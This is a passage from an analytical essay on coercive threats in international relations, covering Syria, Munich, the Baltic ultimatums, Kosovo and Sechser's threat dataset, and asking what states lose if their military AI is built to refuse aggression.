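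The threat explains only part of Assad's decision to give up his chemical weapons. Congress looked likely to refuse, so Assad may have thought strikes were far from certain. Russia, his protector, had its own interest in preventing an American attack and in being seen to settle the matter. Because somebody had to hand the weapons over, the agreement also made Assad a necessary partner at a time when Washington was calling for him to go. The weapons may also have been worth less to him than the aircraft and airfields that the strikes would have hit.

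Writers also disagree about whether the episode was a success. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, lists it among the Obama administration's hollow threats because Assad had stepped over the red line. Chuck Hagel, defence secretary at the time, later argued that the decision not to bomb had damaged American credibility, a claim that *The Credibility Myth Revisited* disputes. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, counts Syria among the countries where American military operations grew partly out of failed compellent threats.

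Some of the disagreement comes from treating two demands as one. Obama's threat failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, but the compellent demand to surrender them succeeded for the stocks that Syria declared. Syria did not give up everything, since international investigators blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017. Even so, the threat removed a large arsenal without a strike, and a state whose forces would have refused to carry out the strikes could not have made it believable. In 2013 the planners had cruise missiles on ships and needed little help from AI, but the same threat in the 2030s might depend on AI much more.

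### Why cheap force makes threats believable

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, provide the link between these cases and AI, although they wrote about autonomous weapons in general and did not consider weapons that refuse. They start from a standard model of bargaining before a war. Let p be the challenger's chance of winning, v the value to it of whatever is in dispute, and c its cost of fighting, in money, lives and political support. The challenger is willing to fight if

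pv − c > 0,

in other words, if what it can expect to win is worth more than the war would cost. When pv − c is below zero, the threat is a bluff. The target has a matching condition, with its own values and 1 − p as its chance of winning.

Autonomous weapons mainly lower c, the cost of using force. Sterbenz and Trager cite a count of 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 in which no pilot died. Once a government has paid to develop such weapons, it can deploy them at little cost, with few soldiers at risk and less opposition at home.

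In this example with invented numbers, Varda has a 0.8 chance of winning a war for Kesh. Its losses from the war would be 90 with crewed forces and 30 with autonomous forces. In the last column, the machines refuse and Varda has to use crewed forces instead, with the same chance of winning.

| Value of Kesh to Varda | Crewed forces, cost 90 | Autonomous forces, cost 30 | Autonomous forces refuse |
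|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 − 90 = −10, a bluff | 80 − 30 = 50, credible | −10, a bluff again |
| 150 | 120 − 90 = 30, credible | 120 − 30 = 90, credible | 30, still credible |

A threat becomes credible when the stakes exceed the cost of fighting divided by the chance of winning, which is 112.5 with human crews and 37.5 with autonomous weapons. If Kesh is worth 100, Varda's threat is credible only with autonomous weapons, so refusal makes it empty. If Kesh is worth 150, Varda would fight with human crews if it had to, so the threat survives refusal. Refusal therefore removes the threats over stakes between 37.5 and 112.5, which Varda could not credibly make before it bought the weapons.

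That result depends on Varda having kept its crews. Armies that buy drones usually pay for them by cutting something else. Suppose that after ten years of such cuts the crews alone would win only half the time. If Kesh is worth 150, Varda now expects to gain 75 at a cost of 90, so it will not fight, and its threat, which was still credible in the table, no longer is. Kesh would have to be worth more than 180 for the threat to be credible. A government in this position would have less compellence than it had before it bought any drones. This version of the argument should worry defence ministries most. The remedy is to keep enough human forces to attack without AI, but that is expensive and undoes some of the restraint that the constraint on AI was meant to provide.

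The constraint would also make the surviving threats harder to communicate. Ostrel cannot observe how much Varda values Kesh, so it has to judge from what Varda does. International relations scholars therefore emphasise costly signals, which are acts that a bluffing state would find too expensive. Some of these are sunk costs, such as the expense of mobilising an army. Others tie the government's hands by making it costly to back down, as when a leader commits himself in public. Sterbenz and Trager draw on the political scientist James Fearon's result that a resolved state can prove its resolve with a less costly signal when war is less costly. Refusal makes war more costly, so Varda would need a more costly signal. A Varda that values Kesh at 150 now has to distinguish itself from one that values it at 100 and is bluffing, which it did not have to do when machines made both willing to fight.

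### What officers told Zegart

In a 2014 essay, the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that drones can make effective threats because they are cheap. Until about then, most theorists would have expected cheap weapons to make poor threats, because a government that risks nothing does not show its determination. Zegart pointed out that sending ground troops shows a willingness to start a campaign but not to continue one, while a government can keep drones flying for years without losing public support. She put the cost of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, an F-22 fighter at ten times as much, and an American soldier in Afghanistan at an estimated $2.1 million a year.

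She then surveyed people who might have to judge such threats. According to Stanford, she questioned 259 experienced foreign officers between 2015 and 2017, while they were attending classes at the US National Defense University and the US Naval War College. She asked about the next generation of armed drones, which would in effect be fighter jets without pilots, rather than the slower Predators and Reapers then in service. In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, she reported that the officers found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones could show resolve in new ways. She argued that drones help with coercion because they can sustain a long conflict, make precise punishment more certain, and shift the relative costs of war in the challenger's favour.

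The survey is useful because its respondents were serving professionals instead of the university students often used in such studies. But it asked for opinions about imagined situations, and Zegart acknowledged that no survey can reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. The respondents were officers whom the United States had accepted for study, so they are not a random sample of the world's militaries and probably include few from the governments it most often threatens. They also advise on war but do not make the decisions. Her conclusions apply to a state with armed drones facing one without them, which has become less common. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that about 100 countries now have access to some kind of military drone.

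More recent writers tend to agree with her about credibility. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group on AI in crisis diplomacy, states that autonomous weapons make threats more credible without large-scale mobilisation. The paper doesn't test this claim, and it also warns that such weapons may lower the threshold for war.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) contradicts Zegart. It holds to the older theory and argues that drones, contractors and borrowed money have made force so cheap for the United States that its threats no longer show whether it cares about the outcome. If she is right, a state gains little compellence from autonomous weapons and would lose little if they refused aggression. Sechser, who reviewed the book, found this odd, because if force really is cheap, an opponent has no reason to doubt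 that a country will use it. He thinks the problem is that American force is not yet cheap enough. Muammar Gaddafi held out in 2011 because the long ground war that might have broken him was still expensive, and Obama had said publicly that he would send no ground troops to Libya.

Sechser's reply is a problem for supporters of the constraint. If what powerful states lack is a ground campaign they can fight with few losses, autonomous ground forces could supply it and might give those states a kind of compellence they have never had. A constrained state would give up this future leverage as well as the leverage it has now. Nobody can yet say how large the future leverage would be, because no army can occupy a hostile country with machines.

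The other criticism comes from counterterrorism. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article in which Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto accept that drones can hurt terrorist groups badly but call them poor instruments of coercion. They argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to tell the target exactly what the attacker wants, or to promise that the strikes will stop if the target obeys. This applies more to armed groups than to governments, which can ask through their embassies what the attacker wants. Still, a low c is only part of what makes a threat work.

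### Two replies from the same model

Sterbenz and Trager's model also gives reasons to think the handicap is smaller than it looks, one of which applies to states that can badly hurt each other. Most of the cost of a war between such states comes from the damage the enemy does to cities and industry at home, which the attacker's autonomous weapons don't remove. In the invented example, suppose Varda's opponent could do it a further 300 of damage. The cost of war would then be 390 with crews and 330 with machines, and the value at which a threat becomes credible would be 487.5 with crews and 412.5 with machines. Refusal would therefore raise that value by less than a fifth, whereas it tripled it against weak Ostrel.

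Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect autonomous weapons to have little effect on crises between such states. To be believed, a challenger will still have to put people in danger, for example by stationing a small force where any fighting would kill some of them. They expect this kind of signal to become more powerful as machines make human losses rarer. A constrained state could send this signal as well as an unconstrained one. However, very fast weapons might make a first strike more attractive even against a powerful enemy, which would give the unconstrained side an advantage that the simple formula leaves out.

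The handicap would therefore fall mainly on a strong state dealing with weaker ones, and the second reply applies to that case. A state that can use force at low cost tends to make threats over smaller issues. Sterbenz and Trager expect a state with autonomous weapons to start pursuing disputes that it previously let pass, and suggest that American involvement in Pakistan and Yemen may have reflected the low cost of drones. Similarly, CNAS's *Behind The Magical Thinking* (2018) found that drones had given policymakers in the Obama administration options they would otherwise have found too costly. Dizikes's article describes research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist and US Air Force reservist, using war games, surveys and historical cases. He found that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, though often without further escalation. In the example,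 the threats Varda loses are over stakes that it would not have sent its own soldiers to fight for. Its government was content without those threats in 2010 and could presumably manage without them again.

This reply is sound for trade disputes and minor border disputes, but it is weaker where the challenger has little at stake and someone else has an enormous amount. Syria's chemical weapons, for example, were a mortal danger to Syrians but only a modest one to Americans. A democracy may be willing to threaten force on behalf of foreigners only when using it would put few of its own soldiers at risk, and those are the threats the constraint removes. Anyone who thinks the 2013 threat was worth making should count that as a real loss, whatever they think of threats over copper.

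Force that is easy to use also has a diplomatic drawback. A very strong state risks little by making a demand, so the target learns little from the demand about how much the state cares. Sterbenz and Trager think that such a state will depend more on its reputation for carrying out threats, because mobilisation costs little and tripwires are out of proportion to the issue. It then has to fight now and then to protect that reputation, and the target may resist to protect its own. The leverage that Varda would give up therefore still involves some wars.

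### When only one side accepts the constraint

The argument is stronger when a rival has machines that obey. Suppose a third state, Tarn, is as strong as Varda and has the same weapons without the constraint. Exclusive rights to buy Ostrel's copper are worth 60 to each state, and each could expect 48 from a war over them. Tarn's threat is credible because the war would cost it 30, but Varda's is not, because it would have to use crews at a cost of 90. Tarn can therefore make demands of weak states on any issue worth between 37.5 and 112.5, while Varda cannot. Over some years, Tarn might gain ports, contracts and friendly governments this way.

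Varda could still promise to defend Ostrel, and its AI would support that promise because helping the victim of an armed attack is lawful. Varda could use its machines for this, so defending Ostrel would be easier than attacking. If Ostrel trusts the promise, it can refuse Tarn. Lawful deterrence can therefore cancel much unlawful compellence.

But the right to help begins with an armed attack, and a threat that succeeds makes an attack unnecessary. If Ostrel decides that Varda's promise is unreliable and signs the contract before Tarn attacks, there is no attack for Varda to defend it against. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, but it gives other states no right to use force to undo the result. Varda's AI would refuse to help reverse what Tarn had gained by its threat. Without that constraint, Varda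 could have answered Tarn's demand with one of its own, or threatened Tarn's interests elsewhere until Tarn backed down.

The same gap appears in small provocations aimed at Varda itself. Dizikes notes that Russia has repeatedly flown drones into NATO territory, where allied forces typically try to shoot them down. If Tarn did the same to Varda, a constrained AI could help shoot down the drones, but once the incursion was over it would refuse to help threaten a punitive strike on the base that launched them. Tarn could then keep probing and lose only a few drones, and Varda would have to rely on sanctions, expulsions and better air defence to make it stop.

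Losing compellence matters less to a state with many allies who trust its promises. It can protect most of the states a rival might threaten, and its ability to hurt the rival at home already limits what each can demand of the other. The loss is greatest for a government that competes for influence over weak states outside any alliance, has let its crewed forces decline, and faces a rival whose military AI doesn't refuse aggression. The United States meets the first condition in several regions, and how far it comes to meet the second depends on what crewed forces the Pentagon keeps as it buys AI systems.

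## The case that fewer coercive threats would be a benefit

George valued a successful threat because it can settle a dispute without a war. People who would welcome fewer threats reply that the target has to give something up for that peace, sometimes its independence. Between 1938 and 1940, Germany and the Soviet Union ended the independence of four countries largely by threats, with almost no fighting.

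### Conquest without a battle

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers lived, and threatened to take it by force on 1 October. Britain and France did not want to fight, so they pressed Czechoslovakia to give way. At the Munich conference, which excluded Czechoslovakia, they agreed with Germany and Italy to give Hitler the region. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications along with the land, so it could hardly resist the next demand.

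That demand came less than six months later. The Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, met Hitler in Berlin at 1:15 a.m. on 15 March 1939. The German diplomat Hewel took the minutes, *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha* (1939). Hitler told Hácha that the German army would invade from all sides at 6 a.m. If the Czechs fought, he would crush them by all available means, and if they let his troops in, they could keep some autonomy. Hácha asked how he was supposed to take four hours to stop a whole nation from resisting, and whether Germany might disarm the Czech army another way. Hitler answered that his decision was irrevocable.

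Hewel's minutes don't record a threat to bomb Prague. But an American prosecutor at Nuremberg said that Hermann Göring had threatened to leave half the city in ruins within two hours if any Germans died, according to the trial transcript on the French history website PHDN. Hácha signed the declaration at half past four. In it, he "confidently placed the fate of the Czech people" in Hitler's hands (Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project, 1939).

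The occupation was brute force, since Germany would have gone ahead whatever Hácha said. Germany used coercion only to keep his army from fighting. The coercion worked and saved lives that morning. Germany then ruled the country for six years and murdered most of the Jews of Bohemia and Moravia.

The Soviet Union took the Baltic states in two steps. In autumn 1939 it forced Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to accept Soviet bases under treaties of mutual assistance. According to a later Lithuanian protest, *the note to the Great Britain Government* (2018), the Soviet Union promised in its treaty with Lithuania to leave the country's sovereign rights and political system alone. At midnight on 14 June 1940, Moscow gave Lithuania nine hours to answer an ultimatum. Moscow demanded a trial for the interior minister and the head of the security police, a new government, and free entry for as many Soviet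 troops as it thought necessary.

*The Decision of the Lithuanian Government to Accept the Soviet Ultimatum* (Remeikis, 1975) presents President Antanas Smetona's memoir of the night his government made that decision. The government had earlier resolved to resist any invasion, even without hope of winning, but had never drawn up a plan. Smetona still wanted to fight, to show Lithuanians and foreigners that the nation wished to be free. His deputy prime minister argued that resistance would only provoke the Soviets into devastating the country, and both the army's commander and his predecessor agreed. The ministers accepted all the Soviet demands. Remeikis warns that Smetona was partly excusing himself in the memoir, but other accounts agree on the outcome.

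Lithuania gained very little by accepting the Soviet ultimatum. The American minister reported that Soviet armoured divisions crossed the border at two in the afternoon, after Moscow had rejected Lithuania's choice of prime minister (Norem, in *The Minister in Lithuania (Norem) to the Secretary of State*). Estonia and Latvia received similar ultimatums on 16 June. Moscow accused the three countries of forming a military pact, a charge that an informant of the American chargé in Moscow called completely unfounded (Thurston, in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*). By August the Soviet Union had annexed all three, and it began mass deportations the following year.

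In each case the first concession made the next one harder to refuse, as Posen's argument about compellence would predict. The cases therefore show that the number of deaths on the day a target complies is a poor measure of the harm a threat does. They do not show that the targets should have fought. Finland refused comparable Soviet demands in 1939 and kept its independence, helped by forests and a hard winter, but it lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its territory.

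### Why coerced treaties are void

For centuries the law favoured the challenger by treating treaties signed under duress as binding. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, cites the eighteenth-century jurist Burlamaqui, who thought such treaties had to bind because otherwise neither side in a war could trust a peace, and each would have to destroy the other. The law changed after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The League of Nations told its members not to recognise any treaty that a state had obtained by unlawful means, and the 1938 Munich Agreement strengthened the case for a general rule against coerced treaties.

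The rule is now Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which makes a treaty void "if its conclusion has been procured by the threat or use of force" in breach of the principles of the UN Charter. Force here means armed force. At the conference that drafted the Convention, the Soviet bloc and many poorer countries wanted to include economic and political pressure, but the industrial democracies resisted, and the conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead. *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state* (Del Negro, 2017) calls treaties obtained by non-military coercion one of the biggest unresolved problems in treaty law.

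The threat must also be unlawful, so states defending themselves can impose terms on an aggressor. And it must have produced the treaty. Rasmussen argues that this requires a fairly direct link, so a settlement that two states negotiate freely, long after a ceasefire, could remain valid even though a war first led them to negotiate.

A treaty that fails this test is entirely void from the start. For private contracts, most countries instead let the victim of duress decide whether to keep the bargain. The treaty rule is stricter because it is also meant to protect states outside the deal, by denying aggressors legal title to what they extort. In Sterbenz and Trager's formula, the rule lowers v, the value of the prize, whereas an AI that refuses to attack raises c, the cost of taking it.

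Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements concluded since 1945 and found only three in which a victim had even arguably ceded territory formally to an aggressor, though such treaties were once common. He doesn't claim that the rule caused the change, since wars of conquest were becoming rarer anyway. His data also leave out the threats that matter most here, because a government that obeys before any fighting starts signs no peace agreement.

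Article 52 is weakly enforced. No international body has annulled a peace agreement under it, and the Convention's conciliation procedure produces only recommendations. In 1981, American government lawyers advised that the agreements that had freed the hostages in Iran were probably void, but President Reagan honoured them. Many demands also leave no treaty to annul. Lithuania's ministers simply accepted Moscow's terms, and a government that dismisses a minister or withdraws a garrison may sign nothing. An AI that refused to support the threatened attack would weaken these threats too.

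The war in Ukraine has revived Burlamaqui's worry. *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation* (Urbanová 2024) applies Article 52 to a possible settlement, as does Rasmussen, who concludes that a treaty giving Russia land in return for peace would be void. He accepts that the rule may make some wars harder to end, but thinks it prevents more wars than it prolongs. An anti-aggression constraint largely avoids this difficulty, because it hinders the attack and leaves governments free to make peace.

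### What makes a threat wrong

Suppose Ostrel's police leave Kesh on the last day of the month and nobody is hurt. Most people would still say Varda did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about what it was.

One answer is that Varda's threat was wrong because of the attack it threatened. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez defended a version of this view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that someone who sincerely threatens to kill innocent people already intends to kill them if the threat fails, and that this intention is wrong even if he never acts on it. Gregory Kavka had argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form such an intention when it is likely to prevent a catastrophe. His argument might excuse a nuclear deterrent, but it would hardly excuse a threat made to obtain copper.

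If a threat is wrong because of the intention behind it, Varda is guilty as soon as it sincerely threatens, whatever Ostrel does next. But a president who knows that his machines will refuse, and that his crews cannot attack without them, is bluffing, because he does not intend to attack. He is guilty of deceit and of frightening people, but not of planning an unjust war. This account also has difficulty explaining why blackmail is wrong. A man who demands money to keep quiet about an affair is threatening something he may lawfully do, yet most legal systems punish him.

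Another answer is that Varda took away Ostrel's freedom to choose. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer held that aggression is wrong because it forces people to risk their lives to keep their rights. A threat makes them choose between risking their lives and giving up their rights before any soldier has moved. On this view, a bluff is as bad as a sincere threat if Ostrel believes it, but does little harm if Ostrel calmly ignores it.

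This account needs a way to tell which choices a target was entitled to make. The Council's ultimatum restricted Iraq's freedom in 1991, but Iraq had no right to keep Kuwait. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) handles such cases by asking whether a proposal would leave people worse off than they have a right to be. When the target is a state, the account must also specify whose freedom counts. Assad lost the choice of keeping his declared chemical weapons, but ordinary Syrians do not seem to have lost anything.

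A third possibility is that the wrong lies in the bargain. Varda gets a mine and gives only a promise not to attack in return, which it already owed Ostrel. On this account only the terms matter, so the Syrian agreement of 2013 could be innocent even though the threat behind it was probably illegal. If Ostrel refuses and Varda drops the matter, there is no unfair bargain to condemn. But if Ostrel sells its copper cheaply because it has seen what happens to Varda's other neighbours, the bargain is unfair even though nobody made a threat.

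The German and Soviet demands were wrong under all of these accounts. In other cases the accounts disagree, and an AI that refuses based only on whether an attack would be lawful matches the first account more closely than the others. It would refuse to back the threat against Assad, a threat that someone concerned with fair terms might approve. It would also do nothing about sanctions that force a poor country into a bad contract.

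### How a threat can trap the state that makes it

Threats are also risky regardless of who is in the right. Once a leader has made a public threat that is hard to back down from, the other side's refusal to comply can push him into a war he didn't want.

In the earlier figures, Varda would lose 10 by fighting with human crews for a Kesh worth 100, so its threat is a bluff. Suppose the president makes the threat on television, and he would now lose 20 in support and reputation by backing down. Ostrel has heard that Varda's machines will refuse to attack, so it does not give up Kesh. The president then fights, because he would lose only 10 that way. Varda would have done better to make no threat. Ostrel suffers 40 units of harm in the war, compared with the 10 it would have suffered by giving up Kesh.

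In this example the constraint made war more likely, because it encouraged Ostrel to defy a president who could still attack without machines. If the president's crews had only an even chance of winning, he would lose 40 by fighting and would back down. The risk is therefore greatest for a government that depends on military AI enough for opponents to defy its threats, but can still attack without it. The constraint reduces this risk only if the government also stops making threats that its forces would struggle to carry out.

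Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia is the usual example of the danger of such threats, although the Austro-Hungarian government wanted a war. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne, in June 1914. When ministers met in Vienna on 7 July, all but the Hungarian prime minister thought a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, and favoured demands so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them. The government delivered the ultimatum on 23 July with a 48-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on its soil.

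The German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's reply on 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war. Austria-Hungary declared war the same day. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany sent ultimatums of its own to Russia and France. Within a week all five of Europe's great powers were at war.

Vienna's ultimatum of 23 July was a pretext for force, and a target cannot make itself safe by conceding to a challenger that hopes it will refuse. Vienna wanted a short war with Serbia alone. The war widened because of the threats and promises that other governments had made to one another, each of which made the war harder to stop. An AI that refused aggression would have been useful here, because it would have refused however Serbia answered. Vienna would have claimed self-defence, since officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped the assassins, but it would have been hard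 to call an invasion a proportionate response to an assassination.

### Kosovo

Kosovo in 1998 and 1999 is the hardest case for the view that fewer unlawful threats would be a benefit. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. During 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces fighting an Albanian guerrilla army burned villages and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire but did not authorise force, which Russia opposed.

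On 13 October 1998, NATO authorised air strikes anyway. The Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, then agreed to withdraw some forces and admit unarmed international monitors before NATO had dropped a bomb. Many of the people hiding in the hills could go home before winter. Eleven days later, the UN Security Council endorsed the agreements in Resolution 1203.

Rasmussen reports an argument that this resolution made NATO's intervention lawful after the fact. The argument could help validate the agreements that the October threat produced, but it is a much weaker defence of the bombing, which began five months later.

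The settlement did not last. The guerrillas returned to positions that the Yugoslavs had left, the army came back, and in January Serbian forces killed about 45 people in the village of Račak. NATO renewed its threat and summoned both sides to talks at Rambouillet in France. Yugoslavia refused the terms, which included a NATO force in Kosovo and an annex giving NATO free movement throughout the country. On 24 March 1999, NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted 78 days. Serbian forces responded by driving more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians out of the province. Most returned after Milošević gave in.

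In 2000, an independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative and led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham published *The Kosovo Report*. The commission judged the intervention illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. It criticised NATO for expecting a short campaign to be enough. It found that the bombing had not provoked the expulsions but had created conditions in which Serbian forces could carry them out.

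An AI under a broad constraint would have refused to support the strikes, so if the force had depended on it, the threat of October 1998 might have failed too. A defender of the constraint could use Rasmussen's argument about Article 52, that a good rule may exclude an option that would have been better in a particular case. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the hope of outside intervention encouraged the guerrillas to provoke Serbian reprisals. But even if the rule were sound in general, the people hiding in the hills would have suffered if the threat had failed.

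A different answer is to build in an exception that no single government can use alone. All nineteen NATO governments had approved the campaign against Yugoslavia. If overriding the constraint had required every member's consent, NATO could have acted over Kosovo, but the United States could not have used AI to invade Iraq in 2003, because France and Germany opposed the invasion. Allies can still agree on a bad war, and a challenger without allies would have no exception.

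### Force short of war

Other writers think traditional just war theory is too blunt for cases like these, because it applies standards meant for an invasion to a night of air strikes. In *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun took up Walzer's suggestion that limited force needs its own ethics. They had in mind drone strikes, raids and no-fly zones, such as those over Iraq in the 1990s. They argued that a state may sometimes use such measures where war would be wrong, because they usually do less damage and have more predictable results. To balance this wider permission, they added the condition that the force must be unlikely to escalate into war.

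If they are right, a broad constraint would rule out some morally acceptable strikes and the threats that depend on them. That favours a narrow constraint, but the AI would then have to judge how likely a strike was to escalate.

Helen Frowe replied in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the separate theory is unnecessary. She argued that just war theory's requirements of necessity and proportionality already allow a small response to a small wrong, and that any judgement of proportionality must already include the danger of escalation. Other critics worry that a special category makes force easier to approve. Evidence that drones lead governments into disputes they would once have let pass gives this worry some support.

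Kosovo is a difficult case for Brunstetter and Braun because NATO leaders expected the campaign to last a few days and it lasted eleven weeks. How far limited force escalates depends partly on the enemy, and NATO misjudged what Milošević would do. A military AI would have the same difficulty predicting an enemy's choices, and it would know less about the politics on either side.

### Whether coercion would fall or move elsewhere

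All of this assumes that fewer threats by constrained states would mean fewer threats in the world. Suppose that Varda and Tarn each make ten unlawful demands of weak states in a decade. If Varda stops, Tarn would have to double its demands to keep the total the same. Tarn might well make a few more, because Varda can no longer answer with threats of its own. But Tarn would still face losses in any fighting, possible sanctions and Varda's promises to defend its friends, so it would probably replace only some of Varda's demands. Even so, twelve demands from Tarn could be worse than ten from each state if Tarn's are harsher. No study has measured this effect for military AI.

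The events of 1938–40 give some support to those who expect coercion to fall. Czechoslovakia lacked a defender because France, which had a treaty obligation to protect it, chose not to fight. Stalin issued his ultimatums to the Baltic states while German armies were crushing the last French resistance, when nobody was left to help them. Allies willing to defend these countries would have served them better than allies able to make aggressive demands, and an anti-aggression constraint would still allow that defence.

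But neither Hitler nor Stalin would have accepted such a constraint. A government that does accept one is likely to have courts and a parliament that already restrain it, so the worst threats would be the last to disappear. Democracies also make unlawful threats, as they did over Syria and Kosovo, but those are among the easiest to defend. A government could try to improve this by offering to constrain its AI only if its rivals did the same. The rivals would need proof that the software did what its owner claimed, and a government that had already constrained itself would have less to offer them.

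Constrained states could also make threats less useful to other countries by refusing to recognise gains made through them. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. That policy helped Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reclaim their statehood in 1991, but by then the annexation had lasted half a century.

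## How often compellent threats succeed

Most compellent threats on record have failed, although Moscow got everything it demanded from the Baltic governments in June 1940. People who think a state whose military AI refuses aggression would lose little start from this failure rate. Their argument looks strongest for powerful states, which are likely to rely most on military AI and whose threats seem to fail most often.

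### How Sechser counted threats

Much of the evidence comes from the dataset Sechser introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. It lists 210 episodes, from the armistice of November 1918 to 2001, in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. Sechser included threats made through conspicuous military manoeuvres as well as in words, but left out threats against rebels and terrorist groups and threats between states already at war.

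Each target counts as a separate episode, so the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 counts twice. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts once, because Japan backed them all with a single threat. Sechser also included probable bluffs, and demands that the challenger may have wanted the target to reject, since the target could not have been sure of the challenger's intentions at the time.

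In his percentages, a threat counts as a success only if the target complied with the main substance of the demands. Partial compliance counts as failure, and so does a later victory by force, such as the one over Iraq in 1991. Iran's release of the American hostages in 1981 doesn't count as a success because the American threat had faded by then.

### The results

By this measure, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded. The table gives Sechser's main comparisons.

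| | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no such advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
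| Challenger made no show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Deterrent threats succeed somewhat more often. Sechser cites Huth's estimate that threats to protect a third state succeed about 59 per cent of the time, and Danilovic's estimate of 50 per cent for such threats among great powers. The gap fits the usual view that compellence is harder, but it is not large. Sechser calls the comparison tentative, because states may make deterrent and compellent threats in different circumstances.

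The rows on military spending and nuclear weapons are the best evidence for the view that little is lost. Challengers with the larger budget or the only nuclear arsenal did worse than the rest. Democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time and other governments 42.1 per cent, although some theorists had expected democratic threats to be more believable because voters can punish a leader who backs down.

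The evidence on shows of force supports the opposite conclusion. Only 6 of the 87 successes came without a mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres, so very few targets gave in to words alone. A constrained Varda could still march its human troops to the river, but Ostrel would learn less from the march if it knew that half of Varda's striking power would not cross. However, the mobilisations may not have caused the successes, since a government that is ready to fight is also more likely to mobilise.

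Each of these comparisons covers only one factor, and Sechser offers them as first checks rather than proof. Strong challengers, for example, may also differ from weak ones in what they demand and from whom.

### The record of the United States

Studies of strong states alone report similar or lower success rates. According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, which introduces a 2025 book of that title by the political scientist Reid Pauly, strong states prevail only a third of the time. Pauly attributes this to targets often expecting punishment even if they comply. In a 2003 book, Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy. Cebul reports that they found no complete success and more failures than qualified successes.

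Chamberlain, who argued that threats are weaker when using force requires little sacrifice, found that American compellent threats worked in 55 per cent of cases during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser objects that these percentages rest on only 19 cases, 11 during the Cold War and eight after it. If the true rate had never changed, a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in five.

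Sechser also disputes three Cold War cases that Chamberlain counts as successes. Chamberlain believes that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, made a secret nuclear threat in 1953 that pushed China into an armistice in Korea, but Sechser finds no evidence that the threat ever reached Beijing. She credits American warships with ending Syria's invasion of Jordan in 1970. Sechser replies that Washington sent the ships to deter the Soviet Union, and that breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. The third disputed case is the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Counting all three as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate.

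A scholar's reading of three events can halve a success rate, and the definitions of a threat and a success matter as much. An earlier count, published by Petersen in 1986, treated every war between states as a failed compellent threat. This exaggerates failure, because some attackers make no demand first, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. The agreement on Syria's chemical weapons is too recent for Sechser's list, but it would be hard to classify. Because Assad kept some of the weapons, the American threat might count as a failure under a strict rule that requires full compliance, even though it achieved more than many threats that succeeded completely on smaller matters.

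The rules also leave out any concessions the challenger makes. The American demand in the Cuban missile crisis counts as a success because Khrushchev removed his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy's promise to take missiles out of Turkey does not lower the score.

### Why strength can make threats fail

If strong states' compellent threats fail because threats are a poor tool, these states lose little by using military AI that refuses aggression. But the threats may fail because the states demand too much, in which case threats are more useful than their success rate suggests. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents a model that supports this second explanation.

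Suppose that Varda can demand any share of Kesh's mines, which are worth 100 in all. If Ostrel refuses, the two states fight, the winner takes all the mines, and both pay the costs of the war. Ostrel will accept any demand up to

p + c,

where p is Varda's chance of winning, in per cent, and c is what the war would cost Ostrel, because a larger demand would leave it worse off than fighting. If Varda knew c, it would demand exactly that much and always succeed. A stronger Varda would demand more, but it would succeed no more often.

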